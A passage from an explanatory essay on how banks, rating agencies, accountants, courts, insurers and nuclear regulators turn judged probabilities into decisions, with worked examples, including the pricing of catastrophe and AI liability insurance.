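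Between the limits, nobody can work out a bank's probability of failure from its accounts alone, because failure also depends on what depositors expect other depositors to do. *Illiquidity Component of Credit Risk* (Morris and Shin, 2009) separates the risk that a borrower's assets are worth too little from the risk that a run closes a solvent borrower. If the first is 4% and the second 3%, the total risk of default is 7%, and an emergency loan can remove at most the 3% risk from a run. Companies face similar runs when their debts fall due on different dates. *Dynamic Debt Runs* (He and Xiong, 2009) shows that each lender may refuse to renew a loan to a solvent company for fear that later lenders will refuse.

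In practice, runs have seldom destroyed healthy banks. Correia and colleagues review American bank failures since 1863 and find that failed banks were nearly always weak beforehand, whether or not they suffered a run. Before the Depression-era reforms that introduced deposit insurance, creditors recovered an average of 75% of what failed banks owed them. In the model, a solvent bank pays at least 1 − ρ of its remaining deposits after a run, so a bank that paid 75% could have been solvent only if the closure destroyed at least a quarter of its loans' value. Milton Friedman called the Bank of the United States, which failed in December 1930, a "perfectly good bank", but later researchers found that it had lent heavily on property and used fraud to hide its condition. Stronger banks usually survived runs by borrowing from other banks, raising capital or suspending withdrawals.

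Expectations may matter more for institutions without such defences. In *Self-Fulfilling Runs*, Foley-Fisher, Narajabad and Verani (2020) attribute at least 40% of an $18 billion run on American life insurers in 2007–8 to self-fulfilling expectations.

The market in default protection can also affect whether a company defaults. Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang (2014), in *Does the Tail Wag the Dog?*, found that downgrades and bankruptcies became more common once investors could trade credit default swaps on a company. A lender who has bought protection has less reason to accept a compromise that would keep the company going, because she is paid if it formally defaults.

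### From analysts' judgement to a letter grade

Many lenders use a rating agency's judgement alongside or instead of their own. To rate a company, analysts at S&P Global first assess its business and financial risks and combine the two assessments into a starting grade. They then consider six factors that might change the grade, and finally any support or interference from a parent group or a government.

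A committee decides the rating, not the analyst who does this work. S&P Global Ratings says that when it rates American public borrowers, the analyst recommends a grade to a committee that includes her backup analyst, several colleagues and an experienced chair, which then votes. HR Ratings, another agency, requires an absolute majority and forbids senior members to press junior ones for their votes. These rules make it harder for one optimistic or compromised analyst to set the grade. They do less to prevent errors that the whole committee shares, as the high ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis showed.

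A credit rating is a letter grade from AAA down to D, which means default. It ranks borrowers, but S&P Global Ratings (2017) warned that it is not "a measure of absolute default probability". Users estimate that probability themselves, as Damodaran did when he looked up how often CCC bonds had defaulted.

Regulators also use letter grades to set capital requirements, where capital means money from owners that can absorb losses. S&P Global Ratings' methodology for ratings-based inputs refers to official tables that link each agency's grades to these requirements, including tables that American state insurance regulators use. In countries that let banks use outside ratings, the international Basel rules require a bank to multiply a corporate loan by a risk weight and have capital of at least 8% of the result, before additional buffers.

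| Borrower's rating | Risk weight | Minimum capital for a $10 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | $160,000 |
| A+ to A− | 50% | $400,000 |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 75% | $600,000 |
| BB+ to BB− | 100% | $800,000 |
| Below BB− | 150% | $1,200,000 |

A committee's vote can therefore double the capital behind a loan even if no one has stated a probability. The United States removed ratings from its bank capital rules after the 2008 crisis because banks and regulators had relied on them too heavily.

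Investment mandates create an even sharper boundary. Many funds promise their clients to hold only investment-grade bonds, those rated BBB− or better. If a rating committee lowers a company from BBB− to BB+, those funds have to sell its bonds, or at least stop buying them, even though its chance of default may hardly have changed. The company's next loan will probably cost more, which makes default more likely and so partly confirms the downgrade.

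Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, so an agency has a commercial reason to please them. S&P Global Ratings responds to this conflict by separating sales staff from analysts, keeping analysts' pay independent of the ratings they give, and publishing yearly studies of how often borrowers with each rating default. The first two measures protect individual analysts, but the agency still depends on borrowers for its income.

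### Expected losses on a loan

A bank that has made a loan has to put a number on the danger in its own accounts. Under IFRS 9, the international standard in force since 2018, it records a loss before anything has gone wrong. The basic calculation multiplies the probability of default by the share of the debt that the bank would lose and by the amount owed. For a loan of $1,000,000 with a 3% chance of default within a year and a 60% loss if it happens,

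0.03 × 0.60 × $1,000,000 = $18,000.

The bank deducts $18,000 from the value of its loans and from its profit, although it will almost certainly lose either nothing or about $600,000.

The IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 9—Impairment*, from the board that sets the standard, repeats its central requirement: "an unbiased and probability-weighted amount" that reflects a range of possible outcomes. PKF's *IFRS 9 expected credit losses* describes how an entity might weigh an optimistic, a realistic and a stressed economy. Suppose the bank with the $1,000,000 loan chooses these figures:

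| Economy | Weight | Chance of default | Share lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 25% | 2% | 50% | $10,000 |
| Realistic | 50% | 3% | 60% | $18,000 |
| Stressed | 25% | 8% | 75% | $60,000 |

The weighted loss is $26,500, almost 50% more than in the realistic case. Multiplying the average chance of default (4%) by the average share lost (61.25%) would give only $24,500, because it ignores that banks recover less in bad years, when more borrowers default. A full calculation also discounts each loss for the time until it occurs.

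The period matters more than the scenarios. While a loan's risk has not risen significantly since the bank made it, the bank counts only defaults that might happen within twelve months. After a significant rise, it counts defaults over the loan's whole remaining life. Take a five-year loan with the same $1,000,000 owed throughout and a 60% loss on default. If the yearly chance of default doubles from 3% to 6%, the one-year loss rises from $18,000 to $36,000. But if the bank judges the rise significant, it must record

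(1 − 0.94⁵) × 0.60 × $1,000,000 ≈ $160,000,

before discounting. A manager who wants to protect this year's profit therefore has a strong reason to argue that the rise was insignificant.

The standard limits that argument by presuming a significant rise in credit risk once a payment is more than 30 days late, and default once it is 90 days late, unless the bank has good evidence otherwise. Before then, the bank has plenty of room for judgement, because the decision depends on what the IFRS Foundation's examples call a "multifactor and holistic analysis".

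American rules avoid the jump by requiring lifetime losses from the start. At 3% a year, the bank would record an expected loss of about $85,000 on the same loan on the first day, before discounting. The drawback is that the bank records expected losses at once but only later records the interest that compensates for them.

### Rules with thresholds

A loan's expected loss is proportional to the probability of default, so even a 3% chance adds to it. Accounting rules for lawsuits and similar liabilities instead set a probability threshold. Under the international standard IAS 37, a company records a provision if it has an obligation from a past event, will more likely than not have to pay, and can estimate the amount reliably. According to ICAEW, the English accountancy body, the provision should be the best estimate of the cost, and the company must disclose less likely liabilities unless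 the chance of paying is remote.

American accounting rules classify possible losses as "probable", "reasonably possible" or "remote", but set no percentages for these terms. A company records a probable loss, meaning one that is likely to occur, if it can reasonably estimate the amount. It describes a reasonably possible loss in the notes to its accounts, and can usually leave out a remote one. Accountants generally take "probable" to mean more than 50%, and often 70% or above.

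Suppose a company may lose a lawsuit that would cost it exactly $10 million. Under IAS 37, the best estimate for a single case like this is usually the most likely outcome, so the company records the full $10 million once its chance of losing passes 50%.

| Chance of losing | Expected loss | IAS 37 | American rules, if "probable" means 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.3 million | Nothing | Nothing |
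| 30% | $3 million | A note | A note |
| 60% | $6 million | $10 million | A note |
| 85% | $8.5 million | $10 million | $10 million |

Under IAS 37, raising the estimated chance of having to pay from 49% to 51% changes the accounts by $10 million, while raising it from 10% to 49% changes at most the wording of a note. The rule suits a lawyer who can say which side will probably win but would refuse to choose between 55% and 65%. It works badly for unlikely disasters. A 3% chance of having to pay $1 billion has an expected cost of $30 million, but if the company considers 3% remote, it may tell its investors nothing about it.

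The thresholds also treat gains more strictly than losses. If the plaintiff in the lawsuit is a company with a 30% chance of winning, IAS 37 doesn't require it to disclose the possible gain, although the defendant must disclose the possible loss. The IASB (2026) was still discussing amendments to IAS 37 in November, but according to Forvis Mazars' *Targeted improvements to IAS 37*, these mainly concern when a company has an obligation.

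Accounting rules also set a threshold for warning that a company may fail. Accounts normally assume that the company will stay in business, or is a "going concern". Under American rules, managers must judge whether the company will probably be unable to pay its debts at some point within a year of issuing the accounts. If so, and if their plans would not solve the problem, they must declare "substantial doubt" about its survival, and the auditor reviews that judgement and adds a warning. International rules require managers to disclose material uncertainties that may cast significant doubt on the company's survival. If "probable" means at least 70%, a company with a 40% chance of being unable to pay its debts need not declare substantial doubt under the American rule, even though an investor would want to know about that risk.

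Auditors also have reason to be cautious because warning about a struggling company may help cause it to fail. After a warning, suppliers may demand cash in advance, and some loan contracts let lenders demand early repayment. But if the auditor stays silent, investors may lend to a company that is about to collapse.

### Probability and magnitude in court

American securities law uses a test that takes the size of an event into account. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). From September 1976, Basic's executives discussed a merger with Combustion Engineering. The company publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating, and in December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Investors who had sold shares after the first denial sued, arguing that the denials had kept the price down.

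The law forbids misleading statements about material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Basic argued that merger talks were too uncertain to be material until the companies had agreed on price and structure. All six justices who took part rejected that rule. The Court approved an earlier judge's remark that the rule "assumes that investors are nitwits", unable to understand that a merger may fall through. Whether talks are material depends instead on weighing both the probability of the merger and its magnitude for the company. Being bought effectively ends a small company's existence, so talks can be material at an early stage even though most fail.

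Suppose a share would be worth $30 without a merger and $46 with one. A 10% chance of the merger is worth $1.60 a share, or about 5% of the price. A new contract worth 20 cents a share would matter much less, even if it were certain. The Court told judges to assess how likely a merger was by looking for signs of serious interest at the top of the companies, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations. Ramsey had similarly inferred what people believed from what they were prepared to do. The Court did not tell judges to multiply the probability of a merger by the gain, and it set no minimum probability.

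The test does not require a company to announce every important possibility. Basic had made false statements, and the Court treated whether a company must speak at all as a separate question. Because the test sets no minimum probability, hindsight can influence how it is applied. A jury that knows the merger went ahead may find it hard to imagine how doubtful it looked two years earlier. The Court accepted that a fixed rule would be easier to follow, but did not think this justified ignoring information investors would want.

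Four of the six justices also held that courts may presume that investors rely on the market price, and that the price reflects public statements about a company. An investor could therefore sue over Basic's denials without showing that she had read them, although Basic could try to rebut the presumption. Justice White objected that courts had "no staff economists" and could not test the theory behind the presumption.

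### What takes the place of a frequency

A bank's auditor cannot check a 3% default probability for one loan against how often that loan defaults, but she can ask what evidence the bank used, whether it treated similar borrowers alike, and whether it changed its method in a quarter when profits were low. IFRS 9 requires "reasonable and supportable information" that the bank can obtain without undue cost or effort, and lets the bank choose its method. Directors are responsible for the accounts, which a regulator may later examine. Rating committees likewise work from published criteria, and courts explain their reasoning and can be overruled by higher courts.

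This partly answers Grace's question about which forms of uncertainty society admits. Institutions accept a subjective probability when an identifiable person or committee has given reasons for it and others can challenge those reasons. But an estimate can pass these checks and still be wrong. For example, two banks that lend to the same company might estimate its chance of default at 2% and 5%, each using a documented method that satisfied its auditor.

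Review also works poorly when the people who make the estimate benefit from delay. Before IFRS 9, banks generally could not record a loss until they had evidence of an event such as a missed payment, so in the 2008 crisis many reported losses long after investors had begun to expect them. Forecasting losses reduces the delay but introduces errors. Banks made large provisions when the pandemic began in 2020, then reversed many of them in 2021 after government support had kept borrowers solvent. Companies facing lawsuits have a different reason to wait, because a provision can show the other side how much they expect to pay.

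In March 2017 the auditors KPMG approved the accounts of Carillion, a British construction company, without a going-concern warning. Four months later Carillion announced that its contracts were worth £845 million less than it had reported, and in January 2018 it went into liquidation.

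## How insurers price catastrophes with little or no record

Insurers sometimes sell cover against disasters that have happened once or never, such as a hurricane stronger than any on record. A bank can look up how often borrowers like its own have defaulted, but these insurers have little or no record to consult. They still have to set a price or turn the customer away.

The price, or premium, has three main parts:

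premium = expected loss + expenses + k × capital.

Expenses include commissions, administration and the cost of settling claims. An insurer needs capital for years when claims far exceed premiums. The yearly return its owners demand on that capital, beyond what the capital earns in safe investments, is *k*.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 homes, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. The expected loss is $1,000 per home. If the claims come from separate kitchen fires, the insurer will receive more than 19 claims in fewer than one year in 200, so it can cover almost any year by holding $900,000 of capital on top of the $1 million in expected claims. If the annual cost of capital, *k*, is 5%, this adds $45 per home. Suppose instead that the risk is a single hurricane, with a 1% chance a year of destroying all 1,000 homes. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs $99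 million of capital, which adds $4,950 per home. With expenses of $200 per home, fire cover costs $1,245 and hurricane cover costs $6,150.

An insurer can lower the second price by using the same capital to back other risks. If it also covers three equally large disasters in other parts of the world, the chance of two happening in the same year is about 0.06%, and the capital charge falls to about $1,240 per home. Insurers therefore pass much of their catastrophe risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers and spread such risks around the world.

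### Catastrophe models

For hurricanes and earthquakes, insurers usually take the expected loss and the worst case from a catastrophe model, a simulation with four steps. For hurricanes, modellers first generate many thousands of possible storms, each with a path, a strength and a yearly rate. They then estimate the wind speed each storm would produce at each address, say 130 miles an hour at a coastal house worth $400,000. Next, they use a damage curve to find the average share of a building's value lost at that speed. If the share is 25%, the damage to this house is $100,000. Finally, they apply the terms of the policy. If the owner pays the first $10,000, the insurer loses $90,000. Adding up the losses on all its policies gives the insurer's total loss in that storm, and repeating this for every storm gives a list of total losses with their yearly rates.

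| Step | Mostly measured | Mostly judged |
|---|---|---|
| Events and yearly rates | Paths and strengths of past storms | Rates of storms stronger than any on record, and the effect of warmer seas |
| Local intensity | Wind readings, maps of terrain | Winds where no instrument has survived |
| Damage | Claims from past storms, engineering tests | Damage to new types of building, and repair costs when builders are scarce |
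| Insured loss | Addresses, limits and deductibles | How courts will read disputed terms |

Suppose an insurer would lose $20 million in a moderate storm (yearly rate 5%), $200 million in a severe one (1%) and $1 billion in an extreme one (0.2%). Its expected loss is $1 million + $2 million + $2 million, or $5 million a year. The extreme storm accounts for 40% of that and for most of the capital the insurer must hold, but its rate is the least certain of the three. Records of Atlantic hurricanes go back to 1851. The chance of seeing no such storm in that time is about 70% at a rate of 0.2% a year, and still about 50% at 0.4%. A record with no extreme storm therefore hardly helps to choose between these rates, yet the higher one would raise the expected loss to $7 million.

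In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (2024), the philosopher Richard Bradley points out that the usual pricing methods ignore doubt about the probabilities themselves. Insurers that use several models often average the results, which hides this doubt further. The average is 0.3% whether two models give 0.2% and 0.4% or both give 0.3%.

### Catastrophe bonds

An insurer can also pass a catastrophe risk to investors by selling a catastrophe bond. Investors put, say, $100 million into an account that holds safe short-term investments. They receive the interest, plus a yearly spread from the insurer. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, usually within about three years, the insurer takes some or all of the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back.

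Buyers of a catastrophe bond compare the probability of any loss, the expected loss and the spread. Suppose a $100 million bond starts to lose money when the insurer's hurricane losses pass $500 million, and loses everything at $600 million. A model might give a 2.6% yearly chance of passing $500 million, a 1.5% chance of passing $600 million, and an expected loss of 2% of the bond's value. If the spread is 6%, investors collect $6 million a year and expect to lose $2 million. Traders say that the bond has a multiple of 3, because the spread is three times the expected loss. Treating the 6% spread as the expected loss would be the same mistake as treating a risk-neutral probability as a belief.

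That mistake is easier to avoid with catastrophe bonds than with company debt, because the documents for a new catastrophe bond usually give the modelled expected loss. However, the multiple is only as reliable as the model. An investor who thinks the expected loss is really 3% would calculate a multiple of 2.

Multiples have recently been low. At the end of 2025, the consultancy Lane Financial put the multiple on new bonds at 2.13, from a spread of 5.45% and an expected loss of 2.56%, according to the trade publication Artemis. Lane Financial's outlook for 2026 was at or below the bottom of the range for the previous 25 years. Artemis (2026) reported that the spread across the whole market rose from 4.88% in late November 2025 to 5.61% on 1 May 2026. Spreads usually widen before the hurricane season starts in June, so this 15% rise doesn't mean investors had become more worried about hurricanes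 in general.

Large disasters move spreads more. Spreads rose after Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022, and Artemis' *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) describes prices as still softening from their 2023 highs. Spreads also widened after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in the autumn of 2024, which attracted more investors, according to the risk managers' association GARP (2025). Competition among investors then helps bring spreads back down. Insurers sold a record $11.3 billion of catastrophe bonds in the second quarter of 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). A hurricane in Florida one year hardly changes the chance of another the next, but it reduces the capital available to cover it. Changes in the supply of capital therefore probably explain much of the movement in multiples.

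### The price of a vague probability

*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) brought together three surveys that asked insurance professionals what they would charge when nobody is sure of the probability. In one, 463 American actuaries, the specialists who calculate premiums, priced imaginary risks. One was a warranty on 100,000 computers, covering a part that would cost $100 to repair. Some actuaries read that the chance of a fault was well established, and others that it was only a best estimate. Some read that the faults would be independent, and others that either all the computers would fail or none would. The table gives the median premium as a multiple of the expected loss.

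| Chance of a fault | Independent, known | Independent, vague | All or none, known | All or none, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 11.1 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When faults are independent, insurers have a good reason to charge more for a vague probability. If the estimate is too low, it is too low for all 100,000 computers, and selling more warranties won't average the error away. That reason disappears when all the computers fail together, because the insurer is then making only one bet. A 1% chance of losing it should be priced the same whether the 1% is firm or a best guess. Yet vagueness raised the premium most in this case, from 1.2 to 11.1 times the expected loss. Some actuaries may not have believed the 1%. Each figure in the table comes from only 14 to 22 people, so the figures are imprecise.

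Underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, reacted less strongly. Some priced coverage for a 1% chance of a $1 million leak from an underground tank, an expected loss of $10,000. They asked for an average of $17,500 when both figures were firm, $27,000 when experts disagreed about the probability, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was also uncertain. Reinsurers showed the same pattern, but only 9% of them replied.

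Actuaries explained their calculations in notes beside their answers. One multiplied a vague 1% chance by a $100,000 loss to get $1,000, divided by 0.7 and rounded up to $1,450. In practice, an underwriter who receives this figure may not know that it already includes an allowance for doubt. If she then adds about 54%, as the underwriters did for the leaking tank, the customer pays 2.2 times the expected loss. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested that actuaries should tell underwriters how much they have added.

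Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) later compared two kinds of vagueness in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*. They asked 80 people who worked for American insurers to price fire, flood and hurricane cover for 1,000 homes, with claims of $100,000 each. Two modelling firms either agreed on an estimate of 1%, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. Average premiums were 25% higher for the range than for the agreed 1%, and 30% higher for the disagreement. People charged more for disagreement than for a range on flood and hurricane cover, but less on fire cover, and only the difference for fire was statistically significant.

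The averages are weaker evidence than they look, because an insurer with no dislike of ambiguity could have charged 25% more just by using the midpoint of 0.5% and 2%, which is 1.25%. The researchers report a check for this, but they give the expected loss at the midpoint as $1,125 when it should be $1,250. The medians are more convincing because they were 50% to 92.5% higher than for the agreed 1%.

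Training doesn't seem to remove the dislike of unknown probabilities. Bocconi University describes an experiment with 84 actuaries at a conference in Berlin, who had an average of 13 years' experience. They were about as averse to unknown probabilities as people with much less training. If people avoided them only because the calculations are complicated, the actuaries should have minded them much less.

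### Cover for the unprecedented

Some insurers price very large risks without trusting any single probability. Berkshire Hathaway, the insurance group long headed by Warren Buffett, agreed to cover part of the losses of the California Earthquake Authority, a public body that insures homes. In his 1996 letter to shareholders, Buffett wrote that he did not know the true odds of having to pay, and that the precision of computer models was "a chimera". He relied instead on charging a price that looked clearly high enough and on limiting how much Berkshire could lose. He put its worst after-tax loss from a huge catastrophe at about $600 million, less than 3% of its book value.

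Suppose informed estimates of the yearly chance of a payout run from 1% to 3%, and the customer will pay 8% of the sum insured. The insurer expects a profit whichever estimate is right, so it only needs to be confident that the chance is well below 8%. Pricing this way fails when an insurer overlooks a risk altogether. In his letter for 2001, Buffett admitted that Berkshire and its competitors had covered terrorism in ordinary policies without charging for it. They had priced from past claims without considering how much an attack could cost.

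The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and insurers that could no longer pass on the risk began to exclude it. In November 2002 Congress created a federal backstop, which the think tank FDD (2026) told the US Treasury was designed to reverse an exclusion. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government shares the largest losses. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, the programme applies once an attack costs the industry more than $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums in the relevant types of policy pays the first $200 million of its own losses. If it lost $700 million, the government would pay 80% of the remaining $500 million, and the insurer would bear $300 million in total. Total payments stop at $100 billion a year.

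The government charges nothing for this in advance, though it can recover money later through a surcharge on policyholders. Premiums for terrorism cover therefore reflect only the part of the risk that insurers keep. Investors have since taken on some terrorism risk. Artemis' *Q1 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) lists a $134.5 million March bond from Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer.

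Nuclear power had the same problem from the start, because in 1957 there was almost no record of reactor accidents. Two pools of insurers offered $60 million of liability cover per reactor, then an exceptionally large sum. A government study that year estimated the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress added $500 million of government cover through the Price–Anderson Act and capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), Hogarth and Kunreuther attribute such sharing between insurers and government partly to ambiguity.

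Today each American nuclear site has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all American reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage. Operators pay most of the money only after an accident, so setting their contributions doesn't require estimating the probability of a large accident, which is the hardest part of pricing. The arrangement works only if the operators can still pay when an accident happens.

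In 2017 the World Bank tried to bring private investors into pandemic insurance by selling $320 million of bonds and arranging $105 million of similar contracts to help poor countries during outbreaks. The safer bonds paid a spread of 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, and the riskier ones paid 11.1 points. The terms specified how many people had to die, in how many countries, and how fast the disease had to be spreading before poor countries received money. An Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 triggered no payment from the bonds, because too few people died in a second country. Covid-19 met the conditions only at the end of March 2020, when it had already killed more than 35,000 people. Holders of the riskier bonds then lost everything, holders of the safer ones lost a sixth of their money, and poor countries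 received about $196 million in all. The spreads therefore priced the chance that an outbreak would meet a detailed set of conditions, and an observer could not have inferred the chance of a pandemic from them.

### Insuring AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers were covering many AI losses without pricing them, much as they had with terrorism before 2001. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also sought exclusions, and regulators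 approved over 80% of such requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

Other insurers are covering AI explicitly. Some British insurers are adding it to their ordinary policies (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*). Since 2018, Munich Re has insured businesses against models that become less accurate as conditions change. In November 2026, Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 policies, types of cover and exclusions. They found that insurers were assessing AI risks one by one, covering some and excluding others. They relied mostly on insurers' public statements,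 so their comparison may overstate what a policy would pay.

One difficulty in pricing insurance for AI agents is that the claims record is short and quickly goes out of date. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's systems. They propose using safety and performance tests as a substitute for claims data. That would help with errors that tests can reproduce, but someone would still have to judge how test failures translate into lawsuits.

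The other difficulty is that many claims could arrive at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses and 300 of them use the same model. If a fault in that model costs each of them $5 million, the insurer owes $1.5 billion. As with the hurricane, the charge for capital could then be several times the expected loss. The Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, also lists very large possible losses among the main obstacles, along with customers knowing more about their own risks than insurers do. In its survey, businesses that had already had serious AI incidents were more interested in buying cover. An insurer that charges everyone the average price may therefore attract mostly the riskiest businesses.

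Several writers want governments to intervene. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for requiring the few leading AI developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a single insurer that they own jointly. Without it, a developer has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could afford to pay, because its owners have limited liability. An insurer that would have to pay for that damage could demand safety measures. Trout would exclude routine losses from the requirement and forbid a developer to insure only with its own subsidiary. He works for a company that specialises in AI insurance and might gain from such a law. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes a staged government backstop modelled on Price–Anderson. Catastrophe bonds are another possibility, but AI Frontiers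 points out that their buyers also rely on data about past damage.

If AI developers had to buy catastrophe insurance, the premiums would put a price on the risk, but only up to the policy's limit. The premium for $1 billion of cover would be the same whether the worst case was $2 billion or $2 trillion. It would also include the charge for capital and probably a large allowance for ambiguity.

### What a refusal reveals

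If an insurer offers $10 billion of cover for $600 million a year and expects to make money, it must think the annual chance of a total loss is below 6%. A quote therefore implies an upper limit on the insurer's estimate, if no government shares the loss and the insurer has not overlooked the risk.

An insurer's refusal to cover a risk puts neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability it assigns to the loss. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of the $10 billion loss is 0.1% a year, which makes the expected loss $10 million. If the insurer has to keep $10 billion of capital for this policy alone, at an annual capital charge (*k*) of 5%, it needs another $500 million a year. Few customers would pay 51 times the expected loss, so the insurer may not offer a quote. At a 3% chance it would need $800 million and might refuse for the same reason. Leung and colleagues list six conditions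 that make a risk insurable, and only one of them concerns estimating its probability and size. The others include independent losses, a limit on the worst case, and a price that both sides can accept.

The reinsurers whom Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed said they would usually cover a risk that was unfamiliar or on which experts disagreed, though they might charge more. But they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing information that could make a difference. When an insurer rejects one AI developer but covers its competitors, it may have found something worrying about that developer. A blanket exclusion of generative AI is much weaker evidence of a problem, because it applies equally to a chatbot that writes advertisements and an agent that controls machinery. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that such broad exclusions could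 create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

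## How public agencies act on judged probabilities

An insurer can turn down a risk it cannot price, but a public agency usually has to decide anyway. Regulators who don't know how likely a reactor is to melt down must still decide whether to let it run, and no market prices that risk. Agencies have therefore developed their own methods for turning judgement into numbers, and their own rules for acting when a number passes a limit.

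### Reactor accidents

Engineers estimate the danger from a reactor by breaking an accident into smaller failures, some of which happen often enough to be counted. An event tree starts from a disturbance, such as a power cut, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. If any one of several faults would cause the failure, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. If the failure requires all of the faults together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

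Suppose an invented reactor loses outside power once in 20 years on average. It has two emergency generators, each with a 3% chance of failing when needed. If they failed independently, both would fail 0.09% of the time. But contaminated fuel, for example, could stop both at once. If shared causes account for one in twenty of each generator's failures, the chance of losing both is about 0.23%. Suppose also that operators would fail to restore power in time in one case out of five. The yearly chance of core damage from this sequence is then

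0.05 × 0.0023 × 0.2 ≈ 0.000023,

or about 1 in 43,000. Adding up all such sequences gives the plant's core damage frequency. Records can supply the rate of power cuts and the 3%. Shared failures are much rarer, and nobody has watched operators handle enough blackouts to measure the one in five.

The first full study of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen directed for the agency that became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The NRC later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure its error bounds were "greatly understated". The study made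 accidents look too unlikely by handling failures with a shared cause poorly, and too likely by giving operators no credit for improvising. Lewis agreed in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right and that there was no way to measure whether they were.

Even so, the group called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, if necessary with "credible subjective probabilities" where data were scarce. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever give high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the 1975 figures probably overstated the risk and at worst understated it by a factor of less than four.

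In January 1979 the NRC (1979) repeated its support for wider use of the method but withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling. In September 1978, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting one of the study's main findings, that small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk. The study's fault trees had identified the kinds of weakness that led to the accident, whether or not its estimate of 1 in 20,000 was sound.

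Understating the uncertainty can also make the estimate too low. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes a plant whose core damage frequency has a median estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year, with a 90% range from ten times lower to ten times higher. Because the top of that range is much further from the median than the bottom, the mean is higher, at 2.7 in 100,000, and the NRC compares the mean with its limits. If the range ran from thirty times lower to thirty times higher, the same median would give a mean of about 8.5 in 100,000.

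The NRC has used these estimates to change what plants must do. Fault trees showed that a complete loss of power was a leading danger, and in 1988 the NRC required every plant to be able to withstand one for a set period. The NRC also uses the estimates to judge requests from plant owners. It counts an increase in core damage frequency of up to one in a million per year as small. If longer maintenance raised each generator's chance of failure in the invented plant from 3% to 3.2%, the frequency would rise by about two in a million per year, so the NRC would examine the request more closely. Siu and colleagues note that many errors affect both the estimate before a change and the estimate after it, so the difference between them is more reliable than either estimate. But the difference can still be wrong. For example, if operators would fail twice as often as the analyst assumed, the increase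 would also double.

NRC staff never base a decision on the estimate alone. They also consider safety margins, backup systems and existing rules, and inspectors check whether equipment performs as the model assumes. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objected in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* that one backup system had proved much less reliable in practice than on paper, while the NRC was letting owners cut tests and inspections based on such studies.

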